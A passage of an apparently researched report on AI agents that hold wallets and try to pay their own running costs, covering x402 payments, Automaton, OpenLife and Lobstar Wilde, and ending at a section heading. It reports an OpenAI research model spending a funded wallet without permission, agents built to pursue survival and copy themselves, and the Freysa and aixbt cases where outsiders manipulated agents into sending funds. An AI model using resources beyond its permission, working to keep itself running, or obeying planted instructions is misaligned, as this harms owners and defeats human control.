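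X also had some control over the agents. At the time of the study, it limited accounts to 2,400 posts a day, banned repetitive automated posting and, from April 2025, had a rule letting it suspend accounts it judged inauthentic. It required accounts that used its developer tools to keep a verified phone number on file. This requirement conflicts with TEE_HEE's method, which removed the phone number so that no human could recover the account. Breaking the rule risks suspension, but following it gives whoever holds the phone a way into the account.

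Phala could also stop renting machines to an agent, and a machine's owner could turn the machine off. An agent with money could in principle move to another host, but Hu and Rong report no case in which one did.

Spore.fun still went further towards self-funding than Truth Terminal. Its agents sold something, kept the proceeds under a key that no human was supposed to be able to reach, and had a built-in way to spend the money on computing. If the treasury really paid for the surviving agent's computing, that agent met the definition of self-funding AI despite its kill switch, though it was far from ownerless.

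### A program that nobody can change

TEE_HEE and Spore.fun required trust in the chip's manufacturer and in developers who could intervene. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent that replaces some of this trust with mathematics. The agent is a research prototype on Solana's test network, where the currency has no value. It uses a tiny neural network with 416 weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds, rather than a language model.

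The weights come from the agent's private key:

W = HKDF(sk, tag)

Here sk is the private key, tag is a fixed label, and HKDF is a standard function that stretches a short secret into a long, random-looking string. The same key always gives the same weights W. When the agent registers, it publishes a fingerprint of W and a zero-knowledge proof that W and its public key come from the same private key.

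At every later step, the network takes in five numbers and returns five. The computer running it sends the blockchain a proof that it calculated the step correctly, the fingerprint of the weights it used, and a signature. A program on the blockchain accepts the step only if the proof and signature are valid, the fingerprint matches the registered one, and the step continues from the last accepted state. Even the operator, who has the key, can't secretly swap in another network and keep the agent's identity. When Suzuki tried this, the program rejected the step.

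One run lasted 2.36 days, with two interruptions on the host's side. In an extension, the program charged the agent's account at each step and would have stopped once the account was empty. The agent earned nothing, so its only funds were those the operator had deposited.

On 2 August 2026 Suzuki permanently gave up the authority to change the programs on the blockchain, so no one can now rewrite the rules that the agent's steps must satisfy.

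This provides only limited security. The key sits unencrypted on one computer, so the operator can seize the agent by copying the key. The operator can also halt the agent by ceasing to compute proofs or by withholding the signed input that each step requires. Anyone who steals the key gains full control, and the agent can't be moved to a new key that the thief couldn't also derive. The checks also don't limit what an agent does. In Suzuki's words, cryptographic identity "certifies provenance, not benignity", and a stranger could keep a harmful agent running by topping up its account.

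The prototype therefore has almost the opposite strengths to TEE_HEE, which hid its key from its developers for a week but relied on a model that outsiders couldn't check. Suzuki suggests combining the approaches by moving the key into an enclave, or by splitting it among several computers so that none ever holds the whole key. Suzuki has built neither design, and both would still need people to provide and pay for the computers.

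## Paying for services and computing without a named customer

TEE_HEE and the Spore.fun agents needed people to supply their computers. Most companies that rent out computers want an account and a card, and so a named customer. In May 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a payment standard that lets a program buy something from a website with a signature from its wallet, without needing an account. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google were among the 40 members of the x402 foundation when it launched under the Linux Foundation in July 2026, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

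### Buying one answer for a cent

x402 takes its name from a web status code. Web servers answer every request with a three-digit code, such as 404 for a missing page. The code 402, "Payment Required", has been in the web's rules since 1997, but nobody had a practical way to collect a few cents for a page.

Suppose an agent wants a figure from a market-data service that charges $0.01 a request. Coinbase's *How x402 works* and Cloudflare's *x402*, a guide from the web infrastructure company that helped develop the standard, describe roughly the following exchange:

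1. The agent's program asks the server for the figure.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the token and blockchain it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for one cent of USDC, and the program sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain side for sellers. The facilitator checks that the payment is valid.
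5. The server looks up the figure.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the gas. USDC's smart contract checks the signature and moves the cent from the agent's balance to the seller's.
7. The server sends the figure with a confirmation of the payment.

Somebody other than the payer can submit the authorisation, unlike Bob's ordinary transfer to Alice, so the agent doesn't need any ETH for gas. According to the crypto custody company Fireblocks, the authorisation contains the payer's and recipient's addresses, the amount, the earliest and latest times at which it is valid, and a number that prevents anyone from using it twice. The facilitator can't raise the amount or send the money elsewhere, because either change would make the signature invalid.

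Both sides take a small risk. In Coinbase's sequence, the server does the work before the money moves, so a buyer who empties its wallet in between gets the work for free. A seller can also take the cent and return a wrong figure, and the buyer has no bank through which to dispute the payment. These risks matter little for a one-cent payment, but an agent that paid a month's server rent in advance this way would be taking a substantial risk.

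Calls to language models fit the scheme less well, because the cost depends on how much text the model writes. x402 has an option called "upto" that lets the buyer authorise a maximum and the seller charge only for what the buyer used. Few sellers offer it, and most set a fixed price per call. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found the option on 259 of about 25,000 listings in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, and 185 of those belonged to one address that had never made a transaction.

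### Who can refuse the payment

The seller can refuse any address, and x402 doesn't prevent it from also requiring a login. The facilitator can decline to check or submit a payment. Coinbase, for example, screens for sanctioned and high-risk addresses. But facilitators never hold the money, and a seller can switch to another one or use the blockchain directly. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, though the largest handled 64% of the payments.

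Circle can freeze USDC at any address, and the blockchain's operator may have some power too. The Bitcoin news site TFTC objects to calling x402 "permissionless" because most x402 payments rely on Circle's token and a network that Coinbase controls. TFTC would prefer people to use Bitcoin, but it is right about this dependence.

Apart from a login, these controls check wallet addresses rather than names. Screening can catch a wallet that has received money from a sanctioned one, but it can't show that a wallet with a clean history belongs to a program no one is responsible for. Anyone can also create a new address for free.

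Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, writes that ordinary financial controls assume a human decision somewhere, such as a confirmation step or a review queue. x402 has no such step between the agent's signature and the facilitator's submission. The payments are also too small to trigger checks on large sums, and so frequent that checks on the number of transactions make little sense.

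### What is for sale

By late 2026 an agent could buy most of the AI model use and web access it needed. Live Bitcoin News' *Coinbase Base records rising AI agent commerce with 43M in activity* lists Venice, which sells text, image, audio and video generation to anyone with a wallet, and BlockRunAI, which passes requests to more than 50 AI models and charges for each call. Browserbase rents out web browsers hosted on its own servers. According to The Block's *Coinbase, AWS enable publishers on CloudFront and WAF to charge AI agents*, websites that use these two Amazon services can also charge agents for reading their pages. Amazon says the services handle about a quarter of the internet.

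A service like BlockRunAI presumably has its own accounts with the companies whose models it resells, so their named customer is the reseller, not the agent. Those companies could still cut off the reseller, which would also cut off every agent that buys through it.

Prices are mostly a few cents or less. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese trade article, gives $0.02 for a typical question to a model and $0.08 for a piece of code. These are rough illustrations, but at two cents a call, an agent making one call a minute would spend $28.80 a day, twice as much as in the earlier example. Transaction fees add little. Coinbase processes 1,000 x402 transactions a month for free and charges $0.001 for each one after that. Card payments cost at least about $0.30 each, according to the security company OpenZeppelin (2026), so a seller who took a card for a two-cent answer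 would lose money.

A server is a different kind of purchase because the agent needs it all the time. Decentralised computing markets rent out machines for this kind of continuous use. On Akash, one of the oldest, a customer describes the machine it wants and the most it will pay, and computer owners bid to supply it. The customer accepts a bid and deposits crypto on the blockchain, and the owner draws payment from the deposit over time. If the deposit runs out, the lease ends. io.net gathers GPUs from many owners and rents them out, and Phala rents the sealed machines that ran the Spore.fun agents.

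In such a market, the basic transaction takes place between two addresses, so the blockchain doesn't require a name. An owner can still refuse a customer or a type of program, and the companies that run convenient websites for these markets can require an email address or more. These companies may change their terms whenever a regulator or a bank asks.

Storage is easy to buy with a wallet, because networks such as Filecoin and Arweave sell it for crypto. Ordinary domain names are harder to buy, because ICANN, the body that oversees them, requires registrars to collect the buyer's name and contact details and to verify an email address or phone number. An agent might register a domain with an invented name and a working email address, but it could lose the domain if somebody reported the false details.

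Agents also have less choice than the number of advertised services suggests. Ling and colleagues matched the 25,163 listings on Base in Coinbase's catalogue to 811 sellers' addresses. Two operators had generated more than three-quarters of the listings from templates and earned roughly $2,234 between them. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, only 474 returned a request for payment. Some of the others may have been working but set up in a way the test didn't cover.

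Even so, an agent needs only a few reliable suppliers. Automaton, an agent whose developer gave it a wallet and told it to earn enough to cover its own running costs, uses services of this kind.

### A register of agents

Sellers and regulators can check a public register to learn about an agent they are dealing with, though few agents are listed. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, sets up three registries as smart contracts. The identity registry gives each agent a non-fungible token that points to a file describing the agent, its services and how to reach it. The reputation registry collects feedback from customers. The validation registry records the results of checks on an agent's work, such as repeating a calculation.

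Anyone can register an agent, and the registry does not check who operates it. An agent can keep the same entry for years and build a reputation under it without revealing its operator. People can also create many addresses and use them to praise their own agent. Hodge notes that owners can declare an agent's address as theirs, but that these declarations are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants don't make them.

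### How many of the buyers are agents

Chainalysis published the most widely quoted figures in October 2026. Grigera Naón reports that x402 had handled about 1,500 payments on Base by the middle of 2025. A little over a year later the total had passed 138 million, and over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. The firm also found that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. FintecDaily, citing the same research, lists model calls first among the purchases.

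Hodge reached a much less favorable result a month earlier. TRM Labs counted 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million, an average of about 26 cents each. Hodge first removed payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. That left $25.62 million, about half the total.

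Hodge then applied two tests to the remaining money. The looser test counted a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. Such payers accounted for 7.5% of it, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in an ERC-8004 registry or have paid more than one seller. Payers that met it accounted for 0.6%, or about $154,000. By these tests, at least 96% of the original $52.7 million was unrelated to AI agents.

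The requirement that payments vary in size is debatable. Hodge assumes that an agent tries different services while a script buys the same thing repeatedly, but concedes that many agents may have a single job. An agent that checks one price feed every hour would fail the test, while a script that buys at changing prices would pass the looser one, so the tests could either miss agents or count scripts as agents.

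Hodge estimates that agents spend only $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. At $24 a day each, $11,000 would cover a month's running costs for about 15 agents.

Ling and colleagues asked a different question, which was whether the money ever reached anyone independent of the payer. They examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They traced where each wallet's money had come from and where the seller sent it next, and grouped wallets with a common source of funds. They then sorted the payments:

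| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money only ever circulated within one closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and seller belong to the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money reached somebody outside any known group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. In another case, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. They made 31.6 million payments to one seller, which sent 98% of the money it received back to the funder.

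Inflating the count this way costs people almost nothing because the facilitators pay the gas. Ling and colleagues calculate that gas for all 136.7 million payments came to only about $355,583, roughly a quarter of a cent each. They suggest that rewards linked to activity encourage the practice. Some payments they classify as "internal" may reflect real purchases that a company records in its own books, since a company that holds wallets for many customers would also fund them all from one source.

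Only $187,861 demonstrably went from an unlinked payer to a service in Coinbase's catalogue. The true amount of independent trade lies between that and $20.3 million, the combined total of internal and unattributed payments.

*The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), from the blockchain data company Bitquery, reached a far larger sum by counting every payment on five blockchains in August that used the same kind of signed authorisation. But people also use these authorisations for purposes unrelated to x402, and 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains. The headline is therefore misleading, as the article itself explains.

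Bitquery found that one wallet on Base had paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days, about three times a second, at 183,820 different prices. Software that pays for model calls by length would be expected to produce varying prices like these, and the money did not return to the payer. The payments might come from a busy AI company, a test or someone trying to inflate the figures, but the ledger does not show which.

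| Source | What it counts | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyrock, cited by OpenZeppelin | Agent payments, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | Over $73 million |
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis, cited by Grigera Naón | x402 on Base to the third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million | Not given |
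| Bitquery | All signed USDC authorisations on five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

The totals differ partly because the analysts cover different blockchains and months, and partly because they use different definitions. Payments aren't labeled as x402, so researchers identify them using lists of known facilitators, which vary. Chainalysis probably uses a narrower definition, because its total is barely higher than the one Ling and colleagues reached for June, although Bitquery counted 9.7 million payments on Base in August alone.

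The larger disagreement, over whether there is a boom or hardly any agents, arises because Hodge went beyond counting payments. Chainalysis's headline figure is the number of payments through a system built for agents, while Hodge tried to find out who had made them. Both can be right, but Hodge's answer is the relevant one for judging how many agents cover their own costs.

The ledger doesn't show who or what chose a payment, or whether the seller delivered anything. Some agents' purchases never appear there individually, because a Circle service collects many signed authorisations and settles only the net amounts in one batch. Dune's *Agentic payments*, which documents another company's data, leaves out the payments that agents make off the blockchain under a rival standard from Stripe and Tempo. Public counts may therefore miss real activity while including a great deal of noise.

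### Selling as well as buying

An agent can use the same system to earn money. Base's *Accepting payments* explains how to have an agent set up a paid service with a single instruction, such as one to sell market data at $0.01 a request. At that price, an agent that costs $24 a day to run would need 2,400 paid requests a day to cover its costs.

Bitquery found that the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August, and two in five took in less than a dollar. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers made another sale in August, but 92 of the 95 sellers with at least 1,000 payments in July were still trading a month later. Many of the failed sellers were probably set up as weekend experiments rather than serious attempts to make a living, so the low median is weak evidence of what a determined seller could earn.

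### Agents that shop for a human customer

Other companies are taking the opposite approach and building payment systems that tie every agent purchase to a known person. OpenAI announced its version on 13 November 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a security check such as a fingerprint. The card network then issues a substitute card number for the payment, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. The user keeps the card's usual right to dispute a faulty purchase, which an x402 buyer lacks.

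ChatGPT Wallet was initially available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with a US-issued card. An agent that uses it has no spending power of its own. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI eventually wants users to delegate more of the decisions. Even then, a cardholder who had identified themselves to a bank would still receive the bill.

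Coinbase's products sit between the two approaches, because the money is crypto but a human customer controls it. In May 2026, Coinbase released a tool that lets agents make transactions from their users' existing Base wallets, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026). Coinbase for Agents, which followed in June, also ties the agent to a human customer. Amazon offers developers comparable controls, which can limit an agent's budget and the time it has to spend it, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026).

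Shops may refuse to serve an agent even when it is buying for a customer. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for users, and eBay changed its user agreement in early 2026 to bar agents that place orders without human review. Steele mentions that other retailers and service providers have also banned agents. Websites can also block agents by accident, because much of the software that keeps out unwanted bots can't distinguish a customer's assistant from a scraper. OpenAI asks businesses that want to accept its wallet to make sure this doesn't happen.

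These bans matter less to an agent whose only goal is to keep running, because it needs computing and data rather than consumer goods. Companies that sell computing and data to software have more reason to accept it as a customer. Amazon's x402 feature works inside a firewall product that websites use to keep bots out, so a site that would once have blocked an agent can now charge it.

An agent with no human customer can receive income in crypto and spend it at shops that require only a cryptographic signature. It can do neither with a card, because a bank must know whose account it is. Crypto also makes purchases of a cent or less practical, though Stripe and others are working on ways to do this that don't require the agent to be anonymous.

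Most agents that now pay in crypto don't appear to need the first advantage. Grigera Naón describes the usual arrangement as an allowance, in which a developer fills the agent's wallet and lets the agent spend without asking each time. Chainalysis found that about 90% of the active wallets it tracked received another deposit within 30 days, and took this as a sign that developers were paying for continuing work. Some of those deposits could be sales revenue, but most sellers earn so little that an allowance is the more likely explanation.

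An agent with an allowance in a wallet is in much the same position as one with a company card until its developer loses interest. A cancelled card stops working at once, but a wallet keeps working as long as it holds money and the agent can use the key. The agent could go on buying model calls and renting its server unattended until the money ran out, or longer if it found a way to earn more.

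## Agents given a wallet and told to earn

In early 2026 several people gave agents a wallet or a fixed sum and let them spend it without asking permission, to see whether they would earn more. The agents spent easily but earned very little through their own work. Only one received a large sum, most of it from a memecoin that strangers launched in its honour.

Most of these agents ran on OpenClaw, which an operator installs on a machine they control and talks to through ordinary chat apps. A feature called the heartbeat wakes the agent at set intervals to look for something to do. Each wake-up costs money even when there is nothing to do, because OpenClaw has to call the model to check. Christopher (2026) warns in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that an agent left on overnight can run up an unexpectedly large bill.

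### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, had an OpenClaw agent that for some weeks could talk only to him and had no access to money. He got bored with this and gave the agent $50,000, an X account, access keys for web search and image analysis, and the means to trade tokens. He called it Lobstar Wilde, and he describes the setup in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* on his blog, pashpashpash.

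Accounts of its goal differ. ForkLog (2026), a crypto news site, reports that on 20 February Pash told the agent to turn the $50,000 into $1 million. Pash writes that he told it to be itself and have fun, and that it wasn't interested in money. The agent's behaviour fits his version somewhat better. It spent much of its time reading and posting about philosophy, and an agent aiming for $1 million would probably have tried to sell some of the tokens that strangers soon gave it.

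Those strangers launched a memecoin called LOBSTAR within days of the agent's first post. They sent the agent about 5% of the supply and named its wallet as the recipient of the creator's trading fees, so it received money whenever anyone traded the coin, whereas Truth Terminal had received only gifts. Lobstar Wilde then fell into a routine of picking someone who was begging in its replies, buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending it to them and posting a haughty remark about it. The remarks drew attention to the coin, which increased trading.

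Pash writes that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of its third day. He credits the fees, but the sum looks too large for fees alone. At the 0.3% that pump.fun paid creators in 2025, earning $250,000 in fees would take about $83 million of trading in three days, and the coin's market capitalisation was only $5 million to $9 million. The fee rate may have been higher, or part of the $300,000 may have been tokens counted at their paper value.

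### A $320 request

On 22 February an X user asked Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, about $320, to pay for his uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR, its entire holding. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000 and Pash at about $450,000. The man sold them for roughly $40,000, because there were too few buyers and the price fell as he sold. The price soon recovered, and ForkLog valued the same tokens at $440,000 when its article appeared.

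The $40,000 sale price is the best estimate of the agent's loss, though selling more slowly might have raised more.

Pash blames a lost conversation. The agent had crashed overnight because its history contained a tool name over the model company's 200-character limit, which made the company's system reject every further call. Pash started a new session, which wiped the agent's working memory but left its files, and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it recovered the habit of sending tokens to beggars, but it did not learn that it already held a gift of some 50 million LOBSTAR, which it had never noted in a file. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, and assumed that everything in the wallet came from the new purchase.

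An X user called Branch suggested that the agent made a decimal error. On this theory, it meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw figure from the trading software and sent 52.439 million. The match with 4 SOL is little evidence for Branch's theory over Pash's, because the agent's whole holding was worth roughly a thousand times what the man had requested, so a thousandth of it would be worth about 4 SOL under either explanation. Branch's theory also requires the mistaken figure to equal the agent's full balance by coincidence. Pash's explanation doesn't, and he had the agent's logs.

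Other people suspected a publicity stunt. MEXC, a crypto exchange, reports that some observers found the timing too perfect, while others took the loss and the chaotic price as signs of a real failure. A stunt would have had a clear motive, since Pash writes that thousands of people liked the agent's post about its blunder, that every insult produced trades and therefore fees, and that within an hour the coin was worth more than before. But it would also have meant giving away something worth $40,000 in the hope that people would find it funny. Pash's account is also detailed and a little embarrassing for him, since he was running an old version of OpenClaw with a bug that the developers had apparently fixed. An accident seems more likely, although the ledger can show only that the transfer happened.

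Under either technical explanation, a simple limit in the surrounding program on how much the agent could send would have stopped the payment, but Pash hadn't set one.

Lobstar Wilde probably took in more than it cost to run. It still wasn't self-funding, because the access keys came from Pash and nothing in his account of events suggests that the wallet paid for the model. It also needed him to restart it. After the crash, the agent sat idle for more than six hours until he noticed and started a new session. It had a large balance, but no program was running that could spend it.

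Its income was also a matter of luck, and agents that had to rely on skill did worse. ForkLog reports that Kevin Xu, head of the company Alpha AI, gave a portfolio to Clawdbot (an earlier name for OpenClaw) and told it to earn $1 million. The agent tried 25 strategies, wrote more than 3,000 reports and 12 new algorithms, and lost all the money.

### Automaton

Three days before Lobstar Wilde got its wallet, the developer Sigil Wen announced an agent program designed from the start to cover its own costs. The project's own description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, presents it as the first AI to support, copy and improve itself with no person involved.

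A human has to start the agent by downloading the program and supplying a name, an Ethereum address for the creator, and a "genesis prompt" containing the agent's first instructions. The program generates a wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway Cloud, Wen's computing service, without a password or a named account. The agent can then use x402 and stablecoins to buy servers, domain names and calls to models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

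The agent's balance determines how it runs. With plenty of credit, it uses one of the best models and wakes often. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops work that can wait. Close to zero, it does almost nothing except look for income, and at zero it stops. Christopher points out that all the parts already existed, and that Wen's contribution was to combine them so that the agent's goal is survival rather than any particular task. Buterin objected to the project within two days.

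An Automaton can edit its own code, install tools and rewrite a file that describes who it is. The program limits how often the agent can make edits and logs each one for the creator to inspect. A successful agent can also copy itself by renting a new server, funding a new wallet and writing the copy's first instructions. The copy must then earn the money it needs to keep running.

Every copy inherits a constitution of three laws, and each law yields to the ones before it:

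1. Never harm a human, which includes deceiving or stealing from one, even if the alternative is running out of money.
2. Earn a living only through honest work that others pay for voluntarily.
3. Never deceive anyone about being an AI, but don't obey strangers.

The program prevents the agent from editing this file, but the laws are text that a model may follow well or badly. Conway Research publishes Automaton under a licence that lets anyone change the code, so an operator can delete the laws before starting the agent.

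There is little evidence that the scheme works. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview that Wen gave two days after the announcement. He said that thousands of Automatons were running and used up server credits within minutes each time he loaded another $1,000. He had reached the limit on his own credit cards. Some of the agents may have been paying customers, but the figures cover spending, not income. Even a computing service that asks its customers for no identification can rely on a person with a credit card to buy its servers.

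Wen was vague about which agents made money. He mentioned software subscriptions and prediction markets, where people bet on events, and said agents with a profitable method had no reason to advertise it. This is a fair point about trading, since others can copy a visible strategy until it stops working. It is less convincing for an agent that sells software, which has to advertise anyway. Wen also expected most agents to fail and a few to do very well.

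An article by Tiphis in *Surviving as an AI Agent* is presented as the work of Fortune Cat, an agent that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours. The article reports that the agent had $7.61 of credit left and had started 371 child agents, all of which had since stopped, some because of network faults and some because they ran out of credit. These were temporary workers with jobs of four hours at most, unlike the independent offspring in Wen's design. The article, which itself asks for tips, lists "revenue models that actually work", including technical writing for tips, but doesn't say what any of them earned.

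Fortune Cat sends "distress signals" when its credit drops below ten cents. The creator is the obvious person to respond, since the program gives them a command for adding money. An Automaton that survives on its creator's money has a sponsor, like any other agent.

No Automaton is publicly known to have covered its costs without its operator's money. Successful agents might be keeping quiet, as Wen suggests, but he had a strong reason to publicise one, because a few weeks of its sales on the ledger would have supported his case far better than a manifesto.

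### Six agents with $600 each

The most detailed records of agents trying to earn come from some of the artificial-life researchers who built the self-copying contract that sells pictures. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six OpenClaw agents that the researchers put online in spring 2026. Two used Claude models, two used Gemini models, one used a GPT model and one used a small open-weight model. Each agent began with a $600 budget that shrank with every model call, and it was supposed to stop when the budget reached zero. Their only assigned task was to keep going.

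None of the six earned enough to keep the experiment going, so from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day.

The first agent, which named itself sami, wasted much of its early budget on the heartbeat, the signal OpenLife used to wake it every five minutes. Each wake-up cost a few cents, and sami found nothing to do. In a blog post under its own name, sami says it spent 85% of its budget this way. The researchers then lengthened the interval, and later let the agents set it themselves.

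Sami's attempts to earn mostly failed because websites shut it out. samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* reports that Dev.to, a site for programmers, banned Sami's account after about 30 days of regular articles, and that Zenn, a Japanese equivalent, suspended it. Sami lost every bid for jobs on a marketplace for AI agents, and a listing on another marketplace brought no work. All of these channels had failed within 40 days. Its only income was $50 for building a bot for a client in the second week.

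The $2,370 is exactly 79 days at $30, so it looks like a budget rather than a sum of bills. The researchers' figures, $600 at the start and $15 a day from 9 May, would put the total closer to $1,100 by then. With either total, the agent earned less than a twentieth of what it cost.

On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays, enough for eight hours at $15 a day. Masumori, Doi and colleagues call the sale the first income any of the agents earned on its own, outside tasks the team had assigned, so the team may have arranged the earlier $50 job.

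For about the first month of the trial, the agents' instructions partly conflicted with their task of earning money. OpenClaw's standard instructions told them that they had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and the researchers removed this passage only in late April. After the change, the agents started far more activity on their own, but their income barely changed. The researchers altered other things in the same period, so they can't isolate the cause of the increased activity.

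Masumori, Doi and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. Phone checks, CAPTCHAs and sign-up forms are designed for humans, so the researchers had to open the accounts themselves. The agents were competent at solving problems they were given but much worse at finding problems worth solving. A business depends on that skill, and coding benchmarks don't measure it. Newer models had overtaken the ones in the experiment by December 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how long the problem will last.

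### One agent sets up another

It is easier for an AI agent to buy the computing it needs to run than to earn the money for it. In February 2026 Roland Bewick, a developer at the Bitcoin wallet company Alby, had an OpenClaw agent set up a second agent. The first agent rented a server, put money in the second agent's wallet and bought credit for calls to AI models. It paid over the Lightning Network, a system built on top of Bitcoin for small, fast payments. Alby (2026) called it the first AI agent to create a "child" bot and pay for its own infrastructure.

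The sellers, LNVPS and PayPerQ, were real companies with other customers. LNVPS rents out servers for Bitcoin and PayPerQ sells access to AI models by the call, and neither asked the agent for identification. *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, a podcast interview with Bewick, presents such sellers as a practical necessity for agents, which can't upload a passport or solve the puzzles that websites use to exclude bots. Bewick also warns of "really big problems" for people whose agents do everything under their owner's name. An owner might want to keep their name off an agent's activity for privacy, but this also makes it harder for others to find out who is responsible for the agent.

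The purchases depended largely on Bewick, who had built the project and decided how much autonomy the agents had. Alby's user guide, *Bitcoin Payments in OpenClaw*, describes the usual setup, in which a person sets up a wallet, creates a secret code that lets other software use it, and gives the code to the agent. The person can set a monthly budget for the connection, and in one of the guide's examples the agent pays only after the user confirms. Neither of Bewick's agents appears to have earned anything, so the experiment covers only the spending half of self-funding.

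*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a more ambitious design, in which programs distribute files, rent their own servers and start copies of themselves. A person launches the first program, and after that the only controls are the economic settings that each copy inherits from the one before. The researchers tested the real code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server market, but had not yet released it on the live ones.

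### Who was in charge

The six questions give fairly similar answers for the four cases, despite the different claims that people made about them.

| | Lobstar Wilde | Automaton | OpenLife agents | Alby's second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Pash | The person who starts it | The researchers | Bewick |
| Who approves actions? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, though people make some changes for the agents | Nobody, as far as the reports show |
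| Who holds the keys? | The agent, and presumably Pash | The agent, and anyone with access to its machine | The agents and presumably the researchers | The agent, and probably Bewick |
| Who pays the costs? | Pash, apart from what the agent gives away | The agent, from its creator's deposit and any income | The researchers | The first agent, with money from Bewick |
| Who can stop it? | Pash, X or the model company | Its creator or Conway Cloud | The researchers | Bewick or the server company |
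| Who keeps the surplus? | The agent's wallet, while Pash leaves it there | The agent's wallet, if there is any | There is none | There is none |

Automaton comes closest to the definition of a self-funding agent, because the agent pays its own bills without anyone's approval. It lacks only a proven income that meets the break-even condition. Lobstar Wilde had that income but no way to pay its own bills. Combining the two would be easy. If strangers launched a popular coin for an Automaton and sent it the fees, the agent could fund itself for as long as people traded the coin.

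As the approvals row shows, almost none of these agents need anyone to approve their payments. This lets them act alone, but nobody is there to catch a bad payment, so an agent can lose its money to anyone who can influence what it does.

### How outsiders got money out

Freysa, an agent launched in late 2024, held a pool of cryptocurrency and had instructions not to give it away. In a public game, anyone could pay to send it a message and try to persuade it to release the money. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the last, up to $4,500. The pool received 70% of these fees.

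Freysa refused 481 messages before the sender of the 482nd won the entire pool of $47,316. The sender had misled the model about what its payment tool did, so it transferred the money out while believing it was receiving a donation. The message cost about $420 by the pricing formula. Nobody could reverse the payment.

Freysa also had a source of income, since people paid to attack it. The 30% of fees that didn't go to the pool probably came to between $16,000 and $20,000, far more than the cost of a few hundred model replies. The Block doesn't report who received it. The game would be a poor template for other agents because it earned money by putting the agent's savings at risk.

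A thief robbed aixbt, the agent that comments on crypto markets, through the dashboard its makers used to run it. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that on 18 March 2025 someone got into the dashboard and gave the agent instructions, and it sent away 55 ETH. Its makers then paused the dashboard and moved the keys. A stronger model might have resisted Freysa's visitors, but it would have been little help here, because the instructions came through a channel the agent had reason to trust. The makers' ability to move the keys also shows that they shared control of the wallet with the agent.

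OpenLife's agents were vulnerable too. One of them accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. This caused no harm, and the agents began keeping notes on how much to trust each contact. An agent that has to find customers can't ignore strangers the way a company's internal assistant can, so it needs some way to identify those who might steal from it.

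An agent can also take money to complete a task when nobody has told it to earn. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model was working on a crypto trading app and couldn't get the free tokens it needed to pay a fee for testing it. The model instead used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens it spent belonged to a test network and had little real value.

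## Whether an agent could run with no owner

OpenAI owned the model that spent somebody else's tokens, could switch it off, and was responsible for what it did. The other agents in the known cases also had someone who controlled them and was responsible for them. An ownerless agent would have no such person or company.

Control here means the power to direct the agent, change it or take its money. A hosting company can switch off an agent's server, but that doesn't make the company the agent's owner, any more than being able to evict a shopkeeper makes a landlord the owner of the business.

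### What ownerless does not mean

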